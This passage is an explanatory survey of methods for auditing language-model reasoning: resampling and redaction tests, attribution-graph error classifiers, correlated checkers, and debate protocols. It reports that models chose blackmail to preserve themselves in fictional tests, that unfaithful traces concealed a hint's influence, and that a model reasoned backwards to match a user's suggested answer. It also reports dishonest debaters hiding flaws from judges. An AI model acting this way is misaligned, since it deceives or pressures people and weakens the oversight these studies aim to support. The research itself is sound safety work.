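Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found that a model often restates a deleted idea a few sentences later, which hides the effect of deleting it. They therefore resampled until the idea no longer appeared. They used fictional scenarios in which models resort to blackmail, sometimes after writing sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing these statements had almost no effect on the decision, while removing the sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. An auditor would be right to link the survival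 sentence to the decision, since the text presents it as a reason, but wrong to treat it as the cause.

The same researchers examined how an unmentioned hint works. They found 40 questions on which a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" made a model more likely to give a wrong answer. For each question, they chose one trace that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of the trace, then the first two sentences, and so on. As they included more of the trace, the model gave the hinted answer more often, and the increase was usually gradual. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30 per cent less often in traces the model wrote after seeing the hint.

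These traces were unfaithful because they left out the hint, but they still changed the answer even after the hint was removed. They are hard to audit step by step because the hint influenced many small choices about which facts to recall and when to double-check, and each choice may look reasonable by itself.

### Removing the cited evidence

Citations raise a similar problem, since a model can recall an answer from its training and then look for a page to cite. *PageRecall* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about machine-learning papers from 2024 and 2025, which the model may have seen in training. An auditor compared each part of an answer with only the pages it cited, and rejected claims that those pages did not state, even true ones. The audit detected whether a citation supported the answer, as intended, but on this data that was almost unrelated to whether the answer was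 right.

Karim and colleagues test citations by redacting them. The model writes each step with the passages it cites and, optionally, a stated confidence. A separate verifier estimates the probability that the context entails the step, first with the cited passages in place and then with their contents blanked out. Let c be the stated confidence, b the verifier's probability without the passages, and e its probability with them. The test compares two amounts of information:

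bits needed = c × log₂(c ÷ b) + (1 − c) × log₂[(1 − c) ÷ (1 − b)]

bits supplied = e × log₂(e ÷ b) + (1 − e) × log₂[(1 − e) ÷ (1 − b)]

Both are Kullback–Leibler divergences for a question with two possible answers. Suppose a model states a claim with confidence 0.95, and the verifier gives it a probability of 0.4 without the cited passage and 0.7 with it. Then

bits needed = 0.95 × log₂(0.95 ÷ 0.4) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 1.01

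bits supplied = 0.7 × log₂(0.7 ÷ 0.4) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 0.27

The passage supplies about a quarter of what the stated confidence requires, so the test flags the step.

As long as b is lower than both c and e, a step passes exactly when e is at least as high as c, so the redaction changes the number of bits but not the verdict. Suppose the verifier assigns a claim a probability of 0.90 without the passage and 0.96 with it. A step stated with confidence 0.95 then passes, because it requires about 0.02 bits and the passage provides about 0.04. An auditor who wants to catch citations that add almost nothing therefore has to check the number of bits as well as the verdict.

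In a synthetic test with Mistral-7B, which had to recall a value from far back in a long text, answers were right 99.5 per cent of the time when the trace passed and 63.7 per cent when it was flagged. On a reading comprehension test with another model, the figures were 81 to 83 per cent and 59 to 62 per cent, but only about a quarter of the traces passed. (Both experiments used a fixed confidence of 0.75.)

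A pass is useful evidence about the answer, but not about how the model reached it. Redaction changes what the verifier reads, and the model that wrote the trace never runs again. If that model answered from memory and then found an excellent citation, the step will pass. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write a valid-looking trace after the fact. To test whether the model used the evidence, they would have to redact the passage before the model answers and see whether the answer changes.

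### What interventions can miss

Even that test can fail if the model has more than one source. Suppose the model has read both the register and the clinic's appointments software, and both give 150 for June. If an auditor redacts either one, the model can take the figure from the other, so neither source seems to matter when tested alone. The auditor could redact two sources at once, but with ten sources there are 45 pairs to try. Bogdan and colleagues list the same difficulty among the limits of their method, since a model may reach an answer in several ways.

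An altered input can also make the model behave in ways it otherwise wouldn't. An error in an early version of Nakamura's software spelled the same invented word differently in different premises. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged the broken chain instead of completing it, which Nakamura at first took for a reasoning strategy specific to that model. Macar and colleagues found that sentences they wrote and inserted into a trace had little effect on decisions about blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects and sometimes prevented the blackmail entirely. An inserted sentence may therefore change nothing because it doesn't fit the trace, rather than because the model doesn't rely on its reasoning.

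The effect of changing a step also depends on where it comes in the trace. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites an experiment in which damaging a step had no effect once the model was 70 to 85 per cent of the way through. The remaining steps might serve no purpose, or the model might have already solved the problem and be checking its work. Bogdan and colleagues excluded these late steps by ending their analysis at the point where the model gave the same answer in more than 98 per cent of continuations.

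The tests with known correct dependencies also rely on artificial material. ProntoQA's sentences all have the same simple form, yet Nakamura's software could not interpret 12 per cent of the comparisons. The F1 score falls from 0.806 to 0.703 if every unscored comparison is counted as a failure. In the clinic trace, no invented word can stand in for "the new booking system works", and nobody has a reference proof showing what the claim should depend on.

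## Can reasoning errors be seen in a model's internal computation?

Changing a model's input or its trace can reveal what the answer depends on, but not how the model computed it. Researchers with access to the model's internals can examine that computation. For example, they could investigate whether the clinic's 30 came from a subtraction or from the manager's remark. They can also look for signs that the computation behind a written step went wrong.

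### How researchers build an attribution graph

A language model represents each fragment of text, or token, as a long list of numbers, which it updates through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the numbers for each token separately. An MLP contains thousands of units called neurons. Many are active at once, and a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have found them hard to interpret.

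One solution is to train a transcoder for each MLP as a more readable substitute. It receives the same input as the MLP and learns to produce the same output, but it has many more internal units and uses only a few of them at a time. These units are the "features" in the Dallas example.

The substitute is never exact. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, describe the usual remedy. For a given prompt, researchers measure the difference between the real MLP's output and the transcoder's, then add it back as an "error node". The substitute network then gives the same result as the original on that prompt, though nobody can read what the error node contains. Researchers also freeze the attention patterns at the values they took on that prompt. One feature's influence on another is then a simple product:

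influence = activation of the source feature × strength of its connection to the target

If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to an "Austin" output has a strength of 0.5, the feature adds 2 to the model's score for "Austin".

A program traces the influences on the model's next token back through the layers to the words of the prompt, and records them in a graph. The full graph is far too large to read, so the program keeps only the nodes and arrows that account for most of the influence on the output. The result describes how the model produced one token. It can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why, because the method holds the attention patterns fixed.

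### A calculation that ran backwards

Lindsey and colleagues, writing in Anthropic's online interpretability journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, used such a graph to examine a misleading calculation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and told it that they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied it by 5, and answered 4.

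The graph showed that the 0.8 came from the user's suggested answer, 4, and the later multiplication by 5. The model had worked backwards to find the number that would produce that answer. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3. When the researchers replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64, the model also wrote 0.8, but the graph showed that it had calculated the square root.

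An auditor with a calculator could see that the cosine is wrong, but could not tell from the text how the model arrived at it. The graph gives a reason to expect that the model would produce a different "cosine" if the user suggested a different answer.

Somebody still has to interpret the graph. *ADAG* (2026) describes a way to automate this, with one language model proposing a description for each group of features and another scoring it. This saves labour, but the audit then depends on language models' judgement again.

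### Training a classifier on the graphs

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether a program could detect errors from such graphs without anyone interpreting them. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), was developed at Meta and has four stages:

1. Replace every MLP in the model with a transcoder.
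2. Draw an attribution graph for each reasoning step, traced back from the step's last token.
3. Prune the graph to the parts that carry about 80 per cent of the influence, and summarise it as a fixed list of measurements.
4. Give the measurements to a classifier, which estimates how likely the step is to be wrong.

The measurements belong to three families.

| Family | What it includes |
|---|---|
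| Global statistics | the number of active features, the probability of the most likely next token, and how widely the probability is spread over other tokens |
| Node statistics | how strongly the features are active, how much they influence the output, and which layers they are in |
| Topological features | how densely the nodes are connected, whether a few hubs carry most of the influence, and the shortest path from the prompt to the output |

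The classifier uses gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each one correcting the mistakes of those before it.

CRV needs the model's internal state at the moment it writes a step, so the researchers could not use existing labelled text. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct evaluate Boolean expressions, such as "(True or False) and True", and arithmetic expressions with up to ten operators. It also solved the school word problems in GSM8K's test set.

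A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled each step after seeing the correct final answer. For the Boolean and arithmetic steps, the researchers also had the small model write out the simplified expression after each step, and a program tested whether its value had changed. They kept a step only if the two methods agreed. They did not run this second check on GSM8K.

Four of the researchers also labelled about 700 of the Boolean and arithmetic steps by hand. They agreed with one another 87.3 per cent of the time and with the larger model 84.1 per cent of the time, and most disagreements were about steps after an earlier mistake. The researchers therefore discarded everything after the first wrong step in each trace. This made the labels cleaner, but it also means the results do not cover errors inherited from earlier steps, which made up about half of all errors in the PERL dataset.

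### What the scores mean for a user

The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. It is given here as a percentage, so guessing scores 50. The other methods in the table use the model's confidence in its output or simpler measurements of its internal state.

| Task | Steps | Wrong steps | AUROC, CRV | AUROC, best rival | AUPR, CRV | Good steps flagged when catching 95% of errors |
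|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 126,624 | 0.2% | 75.87 | 58.81 | 0.97 | 79.17% |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 92.47 | 76.45 | 28.92 | 37.09% |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 70.17 | 62.55 | 14.3 | 79.61% |

CRV had the highest AUROC on all three tasks, so the graphs do contain information about errors. But AUROC doesn't account for how rare errors are, which matters to a user. If 66 of 1,000 GSM8K steps are wrong, catching 63 of them would mean also flagging 744 of the 934 correct steps. A reviewer would have to read 807 steps, and about 8 per cent of them would be wrong, barely more than the 6.6 per cent in the whole set.

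AUPR reflects this problem. It is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, averaged over all detection rates. CRV's AUPR of 14.3 on GSM8K means that, on average, only about one flagged step in seven is wrong. This is roughly twice as good as flagging steps at random, which would score about 6.6.

The classifier might be more useful for identifying correct steps than for flagging incorrect ones. At the same setting, it would pass 190 correct GSM8K steps and three incorrect ones, so about 98 per cent of the steps it passed would be correct. That would save a reviewer about a fifth of the reading.

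Zhao and colleagues also did not compare CRV with the obvious alternative, an LLM judge reading the same steps. They did include classifiers trained on the model's raw internal numbers, but these scored between 52.91 and 56.02, little better than guessing. On two of the three tasks, these classifiers did best with the numbers that represent the words before the first layer has processed them.

### Signs that change from task to task

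If wrong reasoning had a common internal signature, a classifier trained on one task should work on another. The table gives AUROC for each task with different training data.

| Tested on | Trained on the same task | Trained on all three | Trained on one other task (better result) | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 65.18 | 61.58 | 58.81 |
| Arithmetic | 92.47 | 90.51 | 69.59 | 76.45 |
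| GSM8K | 70.17 | 70.62 | 57.04 | 62.55 |

The classifiers transferred poorly between tasks. One trained on Boolean expressions scored 44.37 on GSM8K, worse than guessing, and one trained on arithmetic scored lower on GSM8K than the best competing method. Even within arithmetic, the same model's internal computation seems to go wrong in different ways depending on whether the problem is written in symbols or as a story.

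Training one classifier on all three tasks restored most of the performance, though Boolean accuracy remained more than ten points lower than with a specialised classifier. So one classifier can learn several kinds of error if it has labelled examples of each. For a new task, such as clinic reports, somebody would still have to label steps from those reports before training a classifier.

### How much of the signal is structural?

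Zhao and colleagues call the differences between right and wrong steps "structural fingerprints". They removed one family of measurements at a time on the arithmetic task to find out which families matter.

| Measurements used | AUROC | Good steps flagged at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| All three families | 92.47 | 37.09% |
| Without topological features | 90.89 | 39.19% |
| Without global statistics | 89.62 | 44.54% |
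| Without node statistics | 88.31 | 49.07% |

Removing the topological features, the only family that describes the shape of the graph, reduced the classifier's performance the least. The "structural" signal in CRV depends more on how active and influential the features are than on which nodes connect to which. Some of the global statistics, such as the probability of the next token, are ordinary measures of confidence that don't require a graph. Because the families overlap, this test doesn't show how well the topological features would perform alone.

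Another of the paper's experiments raises doubts about what the classifier detects on word problems. The researchers drew the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step being classified. On arithmetic, AUROC fell from 92.47 to 85.95. On the GSM8K word problems, it hardly changed, from 70.17 to 70.32, and AUPR rose from 14.3 to 16.19. A graph drawn that early cannot record how the model carried out the step, so the classifier may be recognising places where this model tends to fail.

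The shape of a graph can be more informative in other settings. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of three sets of questions that require combining several documents. In both Llama 3 8B and Qwen-3 8B, the graphs for correct answers had longer paths and denser connections, while those for wrong answers were shallower and depended more on a single hub. However, the correct and incorrect answers were to different questions, so harder questions might have produced both the errors and the shallow graphs.

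"Structural" can also refer to the structure of the argument itself. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) reports that simple classifiers given a model's internal numbers could partly reconstruct which statements in a logic problem depend on which others. They did much better than classifiers given only the words or only one statement at a time. The reconstructed structure is closer to the dependency graphs that PARC produces, but the model may contain this information without using it to reach its answer.

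### Two repaired calculations

A pattern that accompanies errors may not cause them. *RESCUE* (2026), a paper on tracing and repairing model errors, notes that for internal signals in general, "decodability does not establish causality". To test for causation, Zhao and colleagues tried to correct mistakes by changing the features that CRV had identified.

In one case, Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7, and ended with 105. CRV flagged the multiplication. In the graph, the researchers found a very active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. They reran the model up to the mistake and set that feature to zero. The model then added 7 to 14, multiplied the result by 7, and reached the right answer, 147.

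In the other example, the model had to evaluate −(5 + (4 × 9)) and answered −42. The researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, which led the model to multiply 41 by −1 and answer −41.

These repairs show that the chosen features affected the next step. But the paper describes two successes and gives no success rate, which isn't enough to conclude that CRV's statistics generally point to the cause of an error. Suppressing a multiplication feature would probably discourage multiplication in a correct calculation too. The researchers could tell the feature was harmful here because they already knew the model should have added first.

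### A warning sign is not a reason

CRV judges a step by how closely its graph resembles the graphs of steps already known to be wrong. It does not identify the step's premises or establish that they support it. The arrows in the graph don't establish support either, because they record influence. In the cosine example, the user's suggested answer strongly influenced the 0.8 but was not evidence for it.

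In the clinic trace, the model may copy the June figure wrongly and then subtract 120 from 180 in the normal way. The computation behind step 3 may therefore look normal even though the step's conclusion is false. In step 4, the model could reach the conclusion that the booking system works through the same ordinary process it uses to complete a familiar phrase. CRV gives only a number, so a user who doubts it has no argument to examine, whereas PARC gives the user a list of premises to check.

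The measurements for right and wrong steps also overlap, which adds to the difficulty. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the measurements in two dimensions, the wrong steps fell inside the area covered by right ones, though part of that area contained only right steps. They interpret the overlap as a sign that many errors are near misses.

### Cost, scale and later tests

CRV's developers present it as a scientific instrument and say that it requires too much computation for routine checking. They trained the transcoders on 10 billion tokens, using 32 high-end processors. Each transcoder had 131,072 features, of which at most 128 could be active for any token. Once the transcoders are trained, every reasoning step still needs its own graph, with up to 4,096 features.

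The findings also come from a single eight-billion-parameter model that writes short, direct solutions. The researchers avoided models trained for long reasoning because their searching and backtracking would obscure the computation behind a single step. Current leading models are trained for long reasoning, so it is unknown whether the same signs would appear in them. In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) report attribution graphs for models with up to 70 billion parameters. But their method omits attention, and the substitutes it uses for parts of the model leave 15 to 20 per cent of the variation in the model's internal numbers unexplained. They also acknowledge that their validation is partly circular.

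CodeCircuit, by He and colleagues, is the closest thing to a replication of CRV. It shares an author with CRV and applies the same approach to code written by the two-billion-parameter model Gemma 2. Classifying each line of code gave AUROCs of 79.89 for Python, 72.21 for C++ and 68.06 for Java, but catching 95 per cent of the faulty lines still meant flagging 78 to 81 per cent of the good ones. AUROCs for transfer between programming languages were only 53 to 62, though the paper calls this transfer "robust". The labels came from GPT-4o, although code, unlike most output, can be tested by running it.

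In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, a separate group, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), reran CRV with Meta's transcoders on a different problem, detecting traces that do not reflect how the model reached its answer. On two of the four datasets, CRV ran out of memory on a processor with 80 gigabytes. On algebra word problems, it was right 63.0 per cent of the time, compared with 73.7 per cent for an LLM judge. On questions about common misconceptions, CRV was more accurate than the judge (68.0 against 61.1 per cent) but had a slightly lower F1 score.

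Shen and colleagues' own method traces only the most informative tokens in each sentence, which cut peak memory use by about half. It then measures how far the resulting graphs differ from a representation of the written reasoning. It was 69 to 78 per cent accurate on the four datasets, but people had labelled the traces as faithful or unfaithful from signs visible in the text. The scores therefore measure how often the method agrees with those readers, and cannot confirm that it detects a real mismatch between the written reasoning and the computation.

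### Reading the neurons themselves

All these graphs describe a substitute for part of the model, but in 2026 several groups argued that the substitute may be unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's own neurons describe its computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders. They traced circuits directly through the neurons. An MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, so these graphs need no error nodes for the MLPs.

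In October, Cammarata argued more broadly in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can study networks directly instead of training a second model to approximate them. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) supported part of this view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, with work from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's computation. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron can still add the same thing in unrelated contexts. For example, one in the Llama model that CRV used adds "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

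If this holds up, it removes the need to train transcoders and the objection that CRV's graphs describe a different network. But freezing the attention patterns would still hide why information moved, and errors would still be rare. A graph of a large model's neurons might also need heavy pruning before anyone could read it. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rose about twentyfold.

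Using neurons may not remove the need for labelled examples either. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons chosen without labels detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. Rerunning CRV on Llama's neurons would show whether the same is true of reasoning errors.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely. It now concentrates on work that can help with safety soon, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activity (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

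Some newer tools try to read the intermediate values in a computation. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes the J++ lens, which translates a model's internal state at each layer into the words most strongly associated with it. In their tests, it found the hidden intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions, though they present the result as preliminary. If such a tool found 120 and 150 inside the model just before it wrote 30, the clinic's manager would have some evidence that the model had subtracted. Changing one of those values and seeing the answer change to match would be stronger evidence.

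## Can an argument pass every local check and still be wrong?

Suppose an argument has 100 necessary steps, and each has a 1 per cent chance of containing an error that the checker missed. If the errors are independent, the chance that the argument has no errors is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. So even when the checker has found no errors in any step, the argument is more likely than not to contain one.

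An error rate of 1 per cent per step is already a demanding standard. If a model gets 5 per cent of its steps wrong and the checker catches four errors in five, about 1 per cent of the steps that pass are wrong. To be 90 per cent sure that all the steps in a 100-step argument are right, a user would need an error rate of about one step in 950. The chance that an argument of N steps has no errors is (1 − ε)ᴺ, where ε is the error rate per step. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows that this chance is at most e^(−εN), so it shrinks exponentially as the argument grows.

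This formula can come close to models' actual results. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) had models assess clinical trials for bias, a task in which earlier answers constrain the answers to ten later questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro respected 98.88 per cent of these constraints, so the formula predicts that it would respect all ten in 89.35 per cent of trials. The actual figure was 88.99 per cent. For Qwen3 32B, the prediction was 11.90 per cent and the actual figure was 8.80 per cent.

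### When errors are not independent

The same 1 per cent error rate can produce very different results, depending on how the errors fall.

| How errors fall across arguments of 100 steps | Arguments with no error |
|---|---|
| One argument in 100 is wrong at every step, and the rest are flawless | 99% |
| Errors are independent | 37% |
| Every argument has exactly one error | 0% |

Errors within a trace tend to cluster. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), the error rate was 3.1 per cent after a correct step and 8.9 per cent after a wrong one. For a given average error rate, clustering leaves more arguments without any errors. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) suggests the opposite because one wrong assumption can set off a cascade, but a cascade only adds errors to an argument that already has one.

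Correlation does more harm when it affects the checkers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

If one checker accepts 10 per cent of false claims and a second accepts 5 per cent, and their errors are independent, they will both accept only 0.5 per cent of false claims. At worst, the first checker accepts every false claim that the second accepts, so 5 per cent pass both and the first checker adds nothing. In one test of 15 open models, the average correlation between the models' text answers was about 0.25. If the two checkers' errors were that correlated, 2.1 per cent of false claims would pass both, about four times the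 figure for independent checkers.

Pairing models from different families made little difference. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairs from the same family jointly accepted 9.8 per cent of false claims, and pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9 per cent. With another method of reading the verdicts, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs.

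An auditor can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, the auditor can ask both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The test misses cases where both models accept only the false claim, because each model's answers are consistent.

Independent arguments for a conclusion help the user because only one of them has to be sound. If three such arguments each have a 37 per cent chance of being flawless, the chance that at least one is flawless is about 75 per cent. But if all three use the same doubtful figure, that chance can be no higher than the chance that the figure is right.

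### A flaw that nobody can find

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems could debate a question too hard for a person to judge. One system splits its answer into smaller claims, and its opponent picks a claim to challenge. They repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge. The judge sees only one path through an argument that may be enormous, so the opponent has to be able to locate the flaw.

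*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes trials with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could build a large argument containing a few wrong steps without knowing which they were. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, but neither could point to the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. It resembles the case in the table where every argument has exactly one error, so any given step is very probably right even though the argument as a whole is certainly wrong.

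Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that it is prime by splitting the range of possible factors below its square root in half and claiming that neither half contains a factor. One of these claims is false. An opponent who could always tell which claim is false would find the factor after about 1,000 rounds of halving, but nobody has published a practical way to factor a number that large.

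A judge might learn to distrust that argument, since finding factors is known to be much harder than testing for primality. Barnes and Christiano found similar but less conspicuous arguments for all the physics questions they studied. In general, the debater keeps relying on plausible claims that may or may not be true, until enough of them are false to support the wrong answer.

Honest arguments can be just as long as obfuscated ones, and can also fail if any step is wrong. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is right, but so is almost every step in an obfuscated one. Suppose one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, and the judge checks 50 steps at random. The judge will find the error only 5 per cent of the time. A judge who started out thinking the argument was equally likely to be honest or obfuscated, and found no error, should now be only 51 per cent confident that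 it is honest.

This is a serious problem for structural oversight, in which a less knowledgeable judge relies on the dependency graph. In the graph of an obfuscated argument, every claim can have premises that would establish it if they were true, and every premise can look plausible. The judge can see that the conclusion depends on 1,000 claims, but that is also true of an honest argument of the same size. Even a cooperative author couldn't point out the flaw, because the author doesn't know where it is. A proof assistant avoids the problem by checking every step, but someone has to formalize the argument first.

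Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it contains many flaws. They believe many important decisions cannot be justified with either kind of argument. An expert's confidence, for example, may rest on years of experience that they can't turn into steps a layperson could check.

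### Prover-estimator debate

The main reply comes from Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In their version, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw and only has to judge how likely each claim is to be true. One system, the prover, defends an answer, and the other, the estimator, supplies the probabilities. Each round has four steps:

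1. The prover splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, separately and in combination.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, and states whether it is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the claim for the next round.

The prover gains points if the estimator's new probabilities conflict with its previous ones in the direction the prover predicted, and loses points if they conflict in the opposite direction. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the prover's score depends on how far the estimate was from the person's verdict. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

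Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system can identify it. The estimator can assign each subclaim a 90 per cent probability of being true and still assign zero probability to all ten being true. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, so the estimate for it will be only ten percentage points too low. If the prover hides another flaw among ten subclaims in the next round, the estimate will be off by at most one point. The prover therefore gains very little from an obfuscated argument.

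The main theorem has two parts. First, if a truthful prover can answer all the subclaims and its argument is stable, it can secure at least a certain reward on nearly every question, whatever the estimator does. Second, for any prover, some estimator can limit the prover's average reward to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover therefore has to answer correctly almost all the time to secure the full reward against every estimator.

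The second part is difficult in practice. The computation the estimator needs grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator exists by describing how to construct it, but nobody could carry out the construction because every step requires the true answers. Developers would have to hope that training finds such an estimator.

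In a stable argument, small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being changed, the conclusion of a ρ-stable argument has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For an argument with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100, so a 1 per cent chance of error at each step could make the argument certain to fail.

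An honest prover whose only argument is unstable will lose, even if both systems can identify its answer as correct. The protocol rejects such arguments by design because it can't tell true ones from false ones. The paper's first version defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who became coauthors found and corrected the error. The revised version is dated July 2026.

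Beth Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it solved the 2020 examples. In the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), she explained that the original problem was to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge could already avoid being fooled by rejecting both.

### Later protocols and tests

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol with an explicit rule for fragile arguments. The opponent can either challenge a subclaim or try to show that the argument depends too delicately on its parts. If the opponent shows this, the argument's author loses. Suppose the author claims that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a conclusion, but no majority does. At least a quarter of the papers listed as supportive must then be misdescribed, so checking 11 of them at random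 would find a misdescribed one about 96 per cent of the time. If the author instead claims that 50 papers out of 99 support the conclusion, one mistake would overturn the majority, so the opponent can object that the argument is too fragile without having to find a mistake.

This protocol works for each question, not only on average, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other debater does. But the chance of catching a lie falls with each added round. If ρ is 4 and the debate has three rounds, a single debate is guaranteed only a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, and it would take about 190 debates to be 95 per cent sure of catching it. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgements only as answers to individual questions.

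The first attempt to train models with prover-estimator debate failed. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes training models with one to eight billion parameters to debate questions about long passages. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent, and its prover mostly earned negative rewards. The provers' subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and deny that scale alone explains it. However, they used only small models and short debates, so they cannot rule that explanation out. They also did not include arguments with hidden flaws, so they did not test the protocol's central promise.

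Evidence on ordinary debate with current models is more encouraging. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for its answer, when the judge was weaker than the debaters but above a certain level of ability. This supports the idea that debate can help a judge who knows less than the debaters, as long as the gap is not too large.

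### Evidence left out of the argument

Suppose the clinic's source document also recorded that a neighbouring clinic had closed in May. A model could leave this out, report the rise in patients correctly and conclude that the new booking system is probably working. A lenient checker might accept that conclusion as plausible, but would be less likely to accept it after reading about the closure.

Omissions of this kind can undermine any argument whose premises only make the conclusion likely, which includes most reasoning about clinics. They can't undermine a valid deductive argument, because its conclusion still follows whatever premises are added. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that human judges in consultancies made many of their mistakes because the adviser obscured relevant evidence.

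One remedy is to have a separate reviewer look for what is missing. In *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), five AI sceptics separately search a scientific paper for limitations that it does not mention, and support each with a quotation. Working separately keeps an early suggestion from crowding out the others. But if the paper never mentions the neighbouring clinic, a sceptic that reads only the paper will probably miss it too.

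Another approach is to record objections alongside the supporting arguments. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) describes a system, LARA, that accepts a claim only if at least one complete argument for it survives the objections. This prevents an author from hiding a known objection, but the system considers only objections that somebody has entered.

Barnes and Christiano found a related problem in their debates, where every claim could be true but the overall impression misleading. They added a question to each round about which answer the claims supported as a whole, so that the honest debater could challenge the impression directly. None of these methods can certify that nothing relevant is missing. Scholars also disagree about what a complete argument should contain. According to *TRACE* (2026), some want to add counter-considerations to the standard list of parts, while others want to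 merge existing parts.

### Several sources with one origin

Suppose three reports state that the clinic saw 180 patients in June, and each cites a different web page. If each page had an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a thousand. If all three pages copied the same monthly summary, and that summary had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would also be 10 per cent. In that case, a dependency graph with three separate arrows into the claim would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

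If there are records of the copying, an auditor can trace each of the three pages back, as VeriTrail does with intermediate texts, and count them as one source if they lead to the same origin. Copying often leaves no such record. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that an argument with enough independent evidence has a stable version, but they leave open whether a human judge can tell that the evidence is independent.

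Language models pose the same problem when they serve as judges, because models trained on similar material can make similar mistakes. Guneet Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence entails another, the same kind of judgement that many link checkers make. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

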